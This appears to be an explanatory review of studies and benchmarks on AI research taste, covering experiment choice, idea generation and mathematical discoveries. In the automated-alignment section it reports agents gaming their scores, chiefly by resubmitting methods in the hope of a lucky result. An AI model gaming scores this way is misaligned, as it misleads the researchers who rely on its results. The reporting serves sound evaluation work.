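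Other weaknesses look more like noise. Reversing the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Showing the models examples of researchers' preferences helped some and made others worse, and the models' explanations often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. Longer reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48% at its lowest setting to 60% at its highest, but it didn't consistently improve any other model.

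A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that neither side in *TASTE* had a fair chance to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal (90 minutes to score 15 proposals and an hour to discuss them), and the models couldn't search the web, so the test compares fairly quick judgements.

### How far researchers agree with one another

Before any discussion, two researchers who compared the same proposals agreed only 53% of the time, about as often as two people tossing coins. Baig and colleagues raised this to 68% by combining discussion with a filter for confidence:

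| Confidence of the first researcher | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion alone did not raise agreement among the researchers. Agreement rose only for strongly confident judgements, which made up 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion. The measure compares each researcher with the two who were not in the same conversation, so two researchers who persuaded each other of an idiosyncratic view would not raise it. Requiring a two-point difference in scores raised agreement to 83%, but left only 18 pairs that answered the same question.

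Most of the improvement therefore came from discarding cases on which researchers disagree. This is reasonable because a test needs an answer key, but it leaves out the close decisions, where a researcher might most want advice.

Researchers can often disagree even when one proposal in each pair really is better. Suppose each researcher independently picks the better proposal with probability *q*. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is *q*² + (1 − *q*)². A rate of 53% gives a *q* of about 0.62. A majority vote of five such researchers would be right about 72% of the time, so a panel could give a useful answer even if its members often disagree.

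That calculation assumes that a right answer exists. The agreement rate can't establish this, but the recorded discussions give some evidence. In about a third of the disagreements, someone had misread a proposal, found it confusing or missed earlier work. In another 23%, the researchers made different predictions, such as how widely a technique would work, which experiments could in principle settle. In 21%, they gave different weights to importance, novelty and ease, and only these disagreements were clearly about values. Research taste can be measured to the extent that disagreements don't come from different values, and measuring it requires many judges.

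### Choosing a project's next step

In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tested models on future directions that researchers had suggested in 19 machine-learning papers, all published after the models' training data was collected. Each model read a project's goal, hypotheses and results, then chose between a direction the project's researchers had suggested and one from a similar paper. For an agent that searches biomedical papers, for example, the researchers suggested adding tools for following citations, and the alternative was to let human experts approve or redirect the agent's decisions.

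Trehan and Chopra showed each of the 80 pairs in both orders. A model that guessed would pick the authors' direction both times in a quarter of pairs, pick the other direction both times in a quarter, and change its answer in half. The eight models picked the authors' direction both times in 45% to 67.5% of pairs, and the other direction both times in 15% to 36%. They changed their answers when the order changed in 12.5% to 29% of pairs, so their choices in those pairs can't have reflected a firm preference.

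Ten people also tried 23 of the pairs, seeing each in only one order, and chose the authors' direction 61% of the time. A model whose answer changes with the order is right in one of the two orders, so its average score in a single order is the share of pairs it gets right in both orders plus half the share on which its answer changes. By this calculation, the best model would score about 75% and the worst between 54% and 60%. Trehan and Chopra don't make this comparison, and the people answered only a filtered subset of the questions, but the results don't suggest that people are much better at this task.

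High agreement with the authors wouldn't prove that a model has good taste either. A rule that always picked the direction closer in meaning to the project description would have matched the authors in 80% of pairs, more than any model did. Authors also use these closing suggestions to list work they are happy to leave to others.

The models' disagreements with the authors followed a pattern. In 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four models consistently chose the alternative. They often passed over new methods and applications in favour of testing an idea at larger scale or in more settings, though this may partly reflect which alternatives they were offered. Most of these preferences remained when the prompt changed, even when the models were asked which direction the original researchers would choose.

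### What research communities did next

*IdeaTaste* compares models' research proposals with the papers researchers went on to publish. Agents running on six language models searched the literature available at the end of 2025 in four areas, including code generation and automated research, and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The papers used for comparison were published by the same research communities between January and August 2026.

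One comparison measures how much the reference lists of models' proposals overlap with those of researchers' papers. The overlap between two lists is the number of works on both divided by the number of distinct works across the two. Two lists of 20 works with 8 in common have an overlap of 8/32, or 25%. Software finds the paper with the most overlap for each proposal, and the proposal with the most overlap for each paper. The combined score is high only if the proposals resemble real papers and cover the range of literature that the community used.

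To compare ideas, a language model summarises each document in five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Software retrieves the five proposals most similar to each 2026 paper, and another model decides which parts match. The score is the share of the papers' parts matched by at least one of the retrieved proposals, with more weight given to parts that rarely match. A shared research plan therefore counts for more than a shared type of contribution.

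The human level is the score that the 2026 papers get when compared with one another. For ideas, it averages about 12%, because people in the same field mostly do different things. The models' proposals averaged about 2%, or 18% of the human level. On citations, they reached 26% of the human level. When the models wrote up to 17 times as many proposals, their scores rose slightly but stayed far below the human level.

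Part of this gap comes from unequal information. Researchers writing in 2026 could react to each other's latest papers, while the agents couldn't search for anything later than 2025. Four of the models may have seen some 2026 papers in training, but they matched fewer ideas than the two older models. The six models also don't include the strongest available, so the figures may understate what the best systems can do.

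*IdeaTaste* concludes that models are limited less by knowing what to work on than by deciding how to do it. Its figures support this only in part. In the field of machine-learning systems, the 2026 papers matched one another on 28% of problems but only 4% of approaches, so people also agree on problems far more often than on approaches. Llama 4 Scout reached roughly a third of the human level on both. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell further behind on approaches, but it also matched fewer than 2% of the problems, which hardly shows that it shares the research community's sense of what to work on.

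#### Proposals that match no human paper

A proposal with no human counterpart could be a good idea that nobody has tried yet. To find out, the *IdeaTaste* team gave 11 reviewers 96 AI proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without saying which were which. Half of each group had a counterpart in the other group and half had none. The reviewers' average scores, converted to a scale of 0 to 100, were:

| | 2026 papers | AI proposals |
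|---|---|---|
| Overall rating, with a counterpart | 50.0 | 39.2 |
| Overall rating, without one | 49.0 | 37.9 |
| Expected success, with a counterpart | 69.0 | 54.2 |
| Expected success, without one | 72.4 | 46.6 |

Reviewers thought the unmatched proposals were the least likely to succeed, which suggests that most of them were not overlooked opportunities. But reviewers rated them only about a point lower overall than the matched proposals. AI proposals were weaker than the papers on average, whether or not they resembled human work.

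The comparison also favours the papers, because the researchers had already done the research and could drop plans that failed. The reviewers were not entirely blind either, since they identified 86% of the AI proposals as AI-written, although they also suspected that 39% of the papers were.

Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but received the lowest ratings. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few, yet reviewers scored its proposals above the papers for soundness, presentation and contribution, though below them for feasibility and expected success. These differences are uncertain because each model contributed only 16 proposals, but agreement with a research community still looks like a poor guide to the quality of a model's ideas.

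### Interesting mathematics problems

Mathematicians often take up a problem simply because it interests them. For *A Matter of Interest* (2025), Mishra, Machino and colleagues asked 63 people recruited online to rate how interesting and difficult they found 18 problems, mostly based on school competitions. Twelve language models rated the same problems.

In the study, each model's average ratings for interest accounted for between 48% and 78% of the variation in people's average ratings (*R*² of 0.48 to 0.78). Ratings from one half of the people accounted for 72% of the variation in the other half's, so the best models predicted the average person's interest about as well as other people did. But the set of questions was small and included "What is 28 + 13?", which nearly any rater would put near the bottom.

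The models seem to have reached ratings similar to people's in a different way. In people, difficulty and interest were only moderately related, with an average *R*² of 0.47. In the models that write out their reasoning, it was 0.9 or higher, so those models almost always rated harder problems as more interesting. A research system that rates problems this way might overlook an easy question with a surprising answer.

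People also differ more than models do. Forty-eight contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad disagreed widely about the importance of features such as a simple, elegant statement. Most models gave nearly the same answer each time, even over 50 attempts. Combining several models reproduced the spread of human ratings better than a single model usually did.

Mishra and colleagues then had three models write problems and removed the invalid ones by hand. New raters gave each model's problems an average of about 60 out of 100 for interest. But no model's ratings of these problems clearly correlated with people's, and the highest correlation, 0.34, could have been due to chance. Models that predicted people's interest well were not noticeably better at writing problems. As in the 2024 study of research ideas, producing candidates seems easier for a model than choosing between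 them. Unlike a good competition problem, a good research problem also usually has to lead to further work.

### Training taste from citations and preferences

If models choose poorly because their training never rewarded good choices, developers could reward models for predicting which research other scientists value. Citations are the easiest examples to collect.

*TastyBench*, a small project from 2025, tested how well models could use this standard without special training. It ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning by how quickly they gathered citations, removed their results and asked models which of two ideas to pursue. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all predicted the ranking poorly, even when the prompt told them to aim for citations. The project didn't test humans, so the result doesn't show that researchers would do better. *TastyBench* also describes citation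 speed as a flawed measure, because it may reflect the authors' fame or access to computing power.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from training a model on 720,341 pairs of papers. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had many more citations. The trained 30-billion-parameter model, Scientific Judge, picked the more-cited paper whichever order they were shown in for 82.7% of test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% without this training. Scientific Judge did equally well on papers published in 2025, after the period covered by its training pairs.

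These results don't really contradict *TastyBench*, because Scientific Judge's task was easier. It compared papers with clearly different citation counts and read their abstracts, which usually state the results. *TastyBench* used papers from one narrow area and hid the results. Scientific Judge may therefore have learned mostly to recognise results that other scientists will find impressive, which isn't the same as research taste.

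Tong and colleagues next used a smaller version of the judge to train Scientific Thinker, a model that proposes ideas. The model writes several ideas for each starting paper, and the judge compares each pair. An idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins, so one that beats six of seven rivals earns about 0.86. After this training, the model's ideas beat those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time.

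However, three language models decided the winners, and nobody carried out the ideas. In the execution study, carrying out AI ideas sharply lowered their ratings. Most of the gain also didn't depend on learning from citations, since the ideas still won 73% of the time when Tong and colleagues used an untrained model as the judge.

Models can also learn from journals' decisions. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) reports that models trained on publication records in eight disciplines judged ideas better than both leading AI systems and experienced gatekeepers. However, it compared the models with people in only some of those disciplines. It describes this skill as Collins's collective tacit knowledge in a form that computers can use. If so, written records preserve more of a community's judgement than Collins expected. But a model trained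 on a community's decisions will probably also learn its fashions and its respect for famous names.

#### Learning one researcher's taste

Citations and publication records show what a research community rewards, but its members may want different things. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to learn individual researchers' preferences in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*. Their system scores each proposal on six criteria, including novelty and generality, then estimates how much weight a particular researcher gives each criterion.

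Suppose proposal A scores 5 for novelty and 2 for generality, while proposal B scores 2 and 5. A researcher who counts novelty double prefers A, by 12 points to 9. One who counts generality double prefers B by the same margin. They disagree about which proposal to pursue, though neither has misjudged the proposals.

Seven quantum-computing researchers each made 15 choices for the system to learn from and 10 to test it. On a measure that gives more weight to confident choices, the system scored 0.69, compared with 0.48 for GPT-5.5 with the same 15 choices in its prompt. But a version with no information about the individual scored 0.68, so nearly all the advantage came from general preferences, which Fan and colleagues had derived from a panel of language models with access to later evidence about each project. Two of the researchers made opposite choices on the same pairs, but 15 examples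 were barely enough to learn such individual differences.

### Error or different taste

In any test that uses human choices as the answer key, a model with better taste than the researchers would lose a point whenever it was right and they were wrong. A low score can therefore mean either that the model has poor judgement or that it has sound judgement but different priorities.

Some of the disagreement is plainly error. If a model's choice changes when two options swap places, it has no stable preference between them. Favouring a proposal because it matches the wording of a question, against instructions, is also hard to call taste. The low scores for expected success in *IdeaTaste* also suggest error, since whether a project will work is mostly a factual question.

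Other disagreements could reflect a different taste. In Trehan and Chopra's study, several models repeatedly made the same choice, which the researchers disagreed with, and a preference for testing ideas at larger scale is reasonable. But models can share a stable preference because they learned from similar text, so their consistency doesn't show that the preference is sound.

Expert review can only partly settle the matter, because the reviewers in *IdeaTaste* work in the tradition that the models failed to match, and Bao and colleagues found that scientists tend to favour ideas close to their own. A fuller answer requires carrying out both the projects that the models prefer and the ones that people prefer, and comparing the results. TasteVal and similar tests score choices by their outcomes in this way. Even this might not settle the argument between Fan and colleagues' two quantum researchers,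 because both projects could succeed and the researchers could still disagree about which result was worth having.

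## Research choices scored by how the experiments turned out

If experimental results determine the score, a model can disagree with every expert and still score well, as long as it turns out to be right. Four studies published between August and October 2026 tested AI systems at least partly this way. They gave the systems different amounts of freedom, from picking one of several programs to thinking up a question.

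### Which program to run next

A research agent can often write a machine-learning program in minutes, but running it may take hours, so the agent has to choose what to run. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could make that choice well.

Their agent had 24 hours on one GPU (the kind of chip that trains neural networks) for each of 20 tasks. Normally it modifies its best program so far and runs the result. Foster and colleagues instead had it write 15 modified versions at each step. The model compared these in pairs in a knockout tournament, and the agent ran only the winner. The model could see the scores of programs that had already run. In a second version of the system, it could first spend five minutes on small pilot experiments, such as training on part of the data.

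On the scale below, 0 is the worst score any agent had received on a task, and 1 is the best published result when the benchmark came out.

| How the agent chose | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| By the model's judgement | 0.711 |
| By judgement after pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| By running every version and keeping the best | 0.748 |

The last row is an upper limit, because Foster and colleagues didn't count the time spent running the losing programs. Judgement alone achieved about 42% of the possible improvement over random picks, and adding pilot experiments raised this to about 70%. With or without the pilots, it took about 15 hours to reach the score that random picks reached in 24.

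The model's picks were therefore only modestly better than random. A guided run beat an unguided one about 59% of the time, and the statistical intervals began barely above 50%. Foster and colleagues didn't test people, so we don't know whether a researcher would have picked better or worse.

They also tested larger models on 1,000 pairs of programs from earlier runs, leaving out near-ties. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the more promising program 65% to 67% of the time. The choice among these models made little difference, but five minutes of pilot experiments raised GPT-5's accuracy to 79%, and four hours raised it to 84%.

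More reasoning also helped, although it had made little difference in ArchitectureIQ. This is probably because the model now had earlier results to reason about. Its choices were more accurate when its explanation mentioned those results.

### Designing experiments for a fixed problem

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models a problem and left them to design all the experiments. They keep the eight tasks secret so that future models can't train on them, but they published another task that they didn't use. In it, the researcher selects 500 million tokens of text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, and a fixed program trains a small language model on the selection. The aim is a low prediction error, averaged over the nine languages with equal weight, but the pool has about 1.5 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu. The researcher has to decide, for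 example, how often to repeat the Zulu text and which web pages to throw out.

The model being tested doesn't write the code, so weak programming can't hide good judgement. Each run repeats the same steps:

1. The model describes an experiment in words.
2. A monitor, which is another language model, rejects the description if it is too vague or dictates the code.
3. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs the experiment on one GPU and reports the results without interpreting them.
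4. The model reads the report and designs the next experiment, until it has used 40 GPU hours.

Twenty-four people with relevant research experience, some recently at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, did the same tasks with the same coding agent. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. Each model's figure is an average over six attempts per task, so the comparison favors the people.

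#### The compute multiplier

Jaffe and Sherburn measure taste by how much computing a researcher needs to reach a given score:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU hours / model's GPU hours

The multiplier is the expert's GPU hours divided by the model's, with each counted up to when it first reached the final score of whichever did worse. If an expert finishes at some score after 40 GPU hours and a model first reaches that score after 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If a weaker model takes all 40 hours to reach a score the expert reached after 10, its multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

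The overall figure is a geometric mean, so multipliers of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another average to 1. Very weak and very strong models are hard to compare directly with the experts, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare each model with GPT-4, the experts or Claude Opus 5, whichever is closest to it in age, and then convert the result.

In this table of selected models, the final score does not depend on how quickly the researcher reached the result. A deliberately weak starting solution scores 0, and the expert baseline scores 1.

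| | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.31–1.09 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |

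Opus 5.5 is the only model here whose whole interval lies above 1. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between them. Opus 5.5 refused one task, but excluding that task from the whole comparison hardly changes its result. Opus 5.5 cost about $282 per run, compared with about $9,123 for an expert.

#### Faster growth in one measure

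The best models' compute multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). But final scores have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout.

The two trends are compatible because late improvements take more computing time than early ones. Suppose an expert reaches 90% of their final score in 10 GPU hours and needs another 30 for the rest. After 40 GPU hours, a model that reaches 90% of the expert's final score has a multiplier of 0.25, while a model that matches the expert has a multiplier of 1. The second model's score is about a ninth higher, but its multiplier is four times as high. Some of the acceleration may therefore come from models reaching scores at which an expert needs many more GPU hours for a small gain.

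The multiplier is still the right figure for a company that is short of GPUs, but it does not mean that the models' research results are getting twice as good every three months.

#### How the models and the experts worked

Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per run, while the best experts proposed about 49. People usually changed one thing at a time, but Fable 5.1 often put several training runs into one experiment. The strongest participants also began by repeating a training run to see how much its score varied by chance, then ignored any later improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated anything. Jaffe and Sherburn conclude that models are still worse than experts at deciding whether a result is significant.

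Thinking for longer raised Opus 5's multiplier from 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting to 1.29 at its highest. When Jaffe and Sherburn also made it keep working while experiments ran, it did about as well as Opus 5.5. Opus 5 used the time to read more widely, predict results and write down when it would abandon an experiment.

The models' progress probably doesn't come mainly from predicting results better. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier runs. Newer models were more accurate, but the improvement was slow. At the current rate, it would take until late 2030 for models to close 90% of the gap between the error of a simple guess (the last experiment's score) and the error that noise makes unavoidable. The recent gains may come more from using results well.

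Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas by having Claude Fable 5 search the literature and classify 540 final submissions from 18 models. The more successful submissions mostly combined published methods, and a few changed one. None contained a component that was new to the literature. But none of the human submissions did either, and 72% of them also combined published methods. TasteVal therefore provides no evidence of insight in the models, but it doesn't show a difference from the experts in this respect.

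#### What the tasks leave out

TasteVal's tasks run on one GPU and come with a quick, reliable score, whereas researchers at AI companies often have to work out what to measure. To see how much having the score helped, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the fall could be due to chance, and the comparison was unfair to the model because the experts had known how their work would be scored. Still, a model that is good at improving a score may be much worse at deciding what to measure.

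The tasks also leave out problem choice, as Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge. They add that the results may understate what models could do with better tools and a budget equal to the cost of the experts.

### What TasteVal does to a forecast

People who forecast AI progress care about research taste because choosing better experiments has the same effect as adding computing power. The AI Futures Model, published by the AI Futures Project in December 2025, includes a scenario called a "taste-only singularity". In it, better taste makes AI research faster, which produces AI with still better taste, and each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last.

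The forecasting model needs an estimate of how quickly taste improves as AI's general capabilities improve. It measures general capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score from the research organisation Epoch AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's developers, had assumed that taste doubles about every 8 points. On TasteVal, the compute multiplier has doubled every 4.6 points since December 2025.

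| | Kokotajlo's figure | TasteVal's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | mid-2030 | late 2028 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Jaffe and Sherburn call these figures naive extrapolations rather than forecasts. They assume that the recent trend will continue, that it applies to AI companies' huge computing clusters, and that problem choice improves as fast as the skills TasteVal measures. Anyone who thinks AI can't choose problems would reject the last assumption, so the new forecast can't be used as evidence against that view. Kokotajlo and two other developers of the forecasting model also supported the design of TasteVal, so the test and the forecast are not fully independent.

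### Why TasteVal and TASTE can both be right

Claude Opus 5 did no better than guessing on Anthropic's *TASTE*. On TasteVal, the same model did about as well as the best experts.

TASTE and TasteVal measure different skills. In TASTE, a model reads two AI safety proposals and picks one, with no results to learn from. In TasteVal, it sees the result of each experiment before it designs the next, so it can begin with a poor idea and recover. A model that often picks the weaker proposal in TASTE may still be good at improving its experiments as results come in.

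The LessWrong post *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* distinguishes strategic taste, which is choosing a problem to work on, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. TasteVal involves only tactical taste, because everyone works on the same problem and a program scores how well they do. The researchers in TASTE also had to consider whether a project was worth doing.

The answer keys differ too, since an unpopular choice that works raises a model's score on TasteVal but counts as an error on TASTE.

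### Starting from a person's idea

Some safety research can also be scored by its results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether agents could find training methods that reduce ten faults that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result the method closed. For example, a method that raised a benchmark result from 60% to 80% closed half the gap. The agents had to improve several benchmarks at once without noticeably damaging the model's general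 abilities.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

This mostly shows the value of repeated attempts. The agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods, so luck raised it somewhat, and the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result. For both reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. But luck doesn't fully explain the agents' result, because on all ten faults the top method also improved a benchmark they had never seen.

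A second experiment is more relevant to whether people need to set the direction. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from one of the human ideas and let the agents choose their own starting point in another 30. The two sets of runs reached similar scores, so the human ideas gave no measurable advantage.

"Direction" here means a method for solving a problem that people had already chosen. People had also picked the benchmarks and decided that general abilities must not suffer. Agents that started with a human idea could drop it after a fair try. Human guidance also reached the agents through the literature. All of them read a survey of earlier research, and on sycophancy, 98% of their methods were variations on one approach, which built on a 2023 paper.

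Scoring by results also gives agents a reason to cheat. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. The researchers did not report any of the 39 as a success.

Such checks are possible only because the benchmarks exist. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much safety research consists of vaguer tasks that are hard to supervise, so an automated research programme could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. In such tasks, running the experiment doesn't settle whether the researcher chose well.

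### Experiments that agents chose themselves

In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) let agents choose the question as well. Six models each worked on seven new papers on language technology, once alone and once as a team of several copies. Each time, they proposed five small experiments to test whether a direction deserved a larger study. They set a threshold for each result, gave the probability that the result would pass it, and ranked the five experiments by how worthwhile they seemed. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, and 412 produced a result.

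Panels of language models judged 194 of the 415 experiments to be sound, valuable and new. Of these, 73 also went beyond the paper in a way that few researchers would think of. About two thirds of the delivered experiments built on the paper, a quarter checked one of its claims, and about 5% opened a new direction.

Many of the ideas were predictable. Kanke had the six models list obvious follow-ups after reading only the paper, and 44% of the proposed experiments matched something on those lists. For one paper, all eight attempts by the four larger models began with the same check of a mathematical argument in the appendix. But GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol together proposed about two thirds of the experiments that were both non-obvious and went beyond the paper.

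#### Ranking their own ideas

The experiment that an agent ranked first was also the auditors' favourite in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. Choosing whichever experiment the agent had written first worked almost as well. The agents' rankings were only 3 percentage points better, with a 95% interval from 8 points worse to 15 points better, so they are weak evidence of taste.

Agents tended to write down obvious experiments first and then rank their list in roughly the order they had written it. Their top choice was the first experiment they had written down 47% of the time. They also knew that all five would run, so a careless ranking had no penalty. An agent that could run only one experiment might choose more carefully.

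The auditors' favourites are not a neutral standard either. The auditors judged the experiments' value after seeing the results, and they preferred experiments that had passed their thresholds, mostly because these gave clearer evidence. An agent could therefore match the auditors' preferences partly by choosing experiments that were likely to pass.

#### Scoring the forecasts

Only the agents' forecasts have an answer key that doesn't depend on an AI system's opinion of their value. Kanke scored these with the Brier score, which is the average of

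(*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose an agent gives an experiment an 80% chance of passing its threshold. The score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the experiment passes and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it fails. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The agents' forecasts scored 0.192 on average. Forecasting the pass rate on the other six papers every time would have scored worse, at 0.240, so the agents' forecasts carried some information about their experiments. But a fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and the five proposals, did about as well, so the agent's search of the literature and the code gave it no measurable advantage. Averaging the forecasts of all six models scored slightly better, at 0.179.

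Passing is a poor measure of an experiment's quality, because the agent sets the threshold. Four agents tested whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. The reviewing models judged that all four results supported the idea. Three agents required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth required 8 and failed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol generally set stricter tests, and their experiments passed about half as often as those of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5.

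The judgements of soundness, value and novelty deserve more caution than the forecasts. Two of the three auditors were models that Kanke was also testing. In a small check, the auditors caught eight of ten faults that another model had planted and raised no false alarms about the originals. But they often disagreed about whether an experiment had followed its plan.

No researchers proposed or ranked experiments for comparison. People who read a new paper may also think of the obvious follow-ups first, and may be just as bad at ranking their own ideas. Kanke suggests giving agents and researchers the same fixed budget to spend on their own experiments.

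## Case reports from mathematics and science: who chose the question

In 2026, AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades, and laboratories tested drugs that AI systems had suggested. These cases are hard to use as evidence because "AI solves problem" covers several jobs: posing the problem, having the key idea, judging that the result matters and checking that it is right. So far, AI systems have rarely done all four.

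*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides mathematical research into choosing questions, developing theories and definitions for approaching them, and proving the answers. It tests only the last. The eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research that they had answered, but withheld the answers at first. To illustrate what the test leaves out, they cite the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes. Before Grigori Perelman could prove it, William Thurston had to find a new way of thinking about geometric objects, and Richard Hamilton had to invent a way to describe how they change.

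For *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran four AI systems on ten new problems, with no human help during the attempts. Thirty specialists refereed the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written each one. For seven of the problems, at least one solution needed only minor revisions or none. One system solved a problem about equations with random noise with a new approach that impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry.

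The systems did best when a problem resembled published work. Three of them solved one problem by adapting a proof that the problem's author had already published, and several solutions copied his terminology and even his labels without citing him. The organisers' selection rules also lowered scores by keeping only problems that several models had failed to solve in short trials, but raised them by requiring a human proof of at most eight pages.

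In First Proof, mathematicians posed every question and judged every answer, so it provides no evidence about AI's ability to choose problems. Abouzaid and colleagues say they do not yet have a concrete proposal for testing whether AI can produce interesting conjectures (statements that mathematicians think are true but have not proved).

### A surprising idea about unit distances

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs. A square grid can do better if the unit is a distance that occurs in many directions. For example, a grid point can have 12 others at a distance of 5 times the grid spacing. Four are along its row and column, and eight are 3 steps away in one direction and 4 in the other. Shrinking the grid by a factor of five makes all these distances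 one unit. Larger grids allow distances that occur in more directions, so the number of pairs grows slightly faster than *n*.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. For any exponent above 1, such as 1.01, the number of pairs should stay below *n* raised to that power once *n* is large enough. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. Nine mathematicians gave a simplified proof and their reactions in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

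Each point on Erdős's grid can be written as a number. The point three across and four up, for example, is 3 + 4*i*, where *i* is the square root of −1. A natural way to try to improve on the grid is to use a richer number system, keep it fixed and take more and more points. Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains that every such system gives essentially Erdős's result again. So nothing suggests that changing the system would help.

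The model instead kept the size limit fixed and used an endless sequence of number systems, each with more dimensions than the last. The numbers in each system form a regular pattern of points in many dimensions, which the construction projects onto the plane. Suppose each extra dimension multiplies the number of points by at most *A* and the number of unit-distance pairs by at least *B*. After *f* dimensions there are at most *A*^*f* points and at least *B*^*f* pairs, so

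pairs ≥ *n*^(log *B* / log *A*)

The exponent is above 1 if *B* is larger than *A*. With *A* = 100 and *B* = 110, it would be about 1.02. The hard part is finding number systems in which *B* stays larger than *A* as the dimensions increase. The model used a family of systems known from work by Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich in the 1960s.

The improvement is tiny. In Alon and colleagues' explicit example, the exponent is above 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so the extra factor would not reach 2 until *n* had about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. But any fixed improvement is enough to disprove the conjecture.

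#### How much of the idea was new?

Erdős posed the problem and offered $500 for a proof or disproof, and OpenAI gave it to the model. According to Alon and colleagues, the model produced the proof in one attempt, and people used another AI tool to improve the writing.

The nine mathematicians differ on how surprising the idea is. Arul Shankar thinks the model had original and ingenious ideas. It spent most of its written reasoning looking for a counterexample, although most experts thought Erdős was right. Shankar attributes this to some combination of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a tendency to attempt constructions. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of using more and more dimensions, but found the prospect daunting.

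Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, was less surprised once he learned that the construction extended Erdős's own grid. To find it, a person would have had to doubt Erdős, keep exploring an unpromising approach and know the right number theory. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks a group of suitable experts would have found a counterexample if they had looked for one, but she sees no particular reason why anyone would have assembled such a group.

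This is the best evidence of insight in an AI system so far. Specialists had not thought of the construction or had dismissed the approach, and there is no sign that anyone hinted at it. The ingredients were already in the literature, as they are for many human breakthroughs. Like AlphaGo with move 37, the model succeeded by pursuing something experts would probably have rejected.

Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, was relieved that the model had found a counterexample, because he thought a proof would have needed a major new idea. He would still have recommended the paper to a leading journal. He also guesses that AI will soon be good at asking interesting questions.

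The proof is hardly in doubt. The nine mathematicians checked it, and *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes two independent versions in Lean, a language that lets software check every step of a proof. Both versions assume two older theorems without proving them.

Another system may have had the same idea. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro arrived at the central approach without internet access. This is the developers' own claim, and they already knew that a counterexample existed when they chose the problem.

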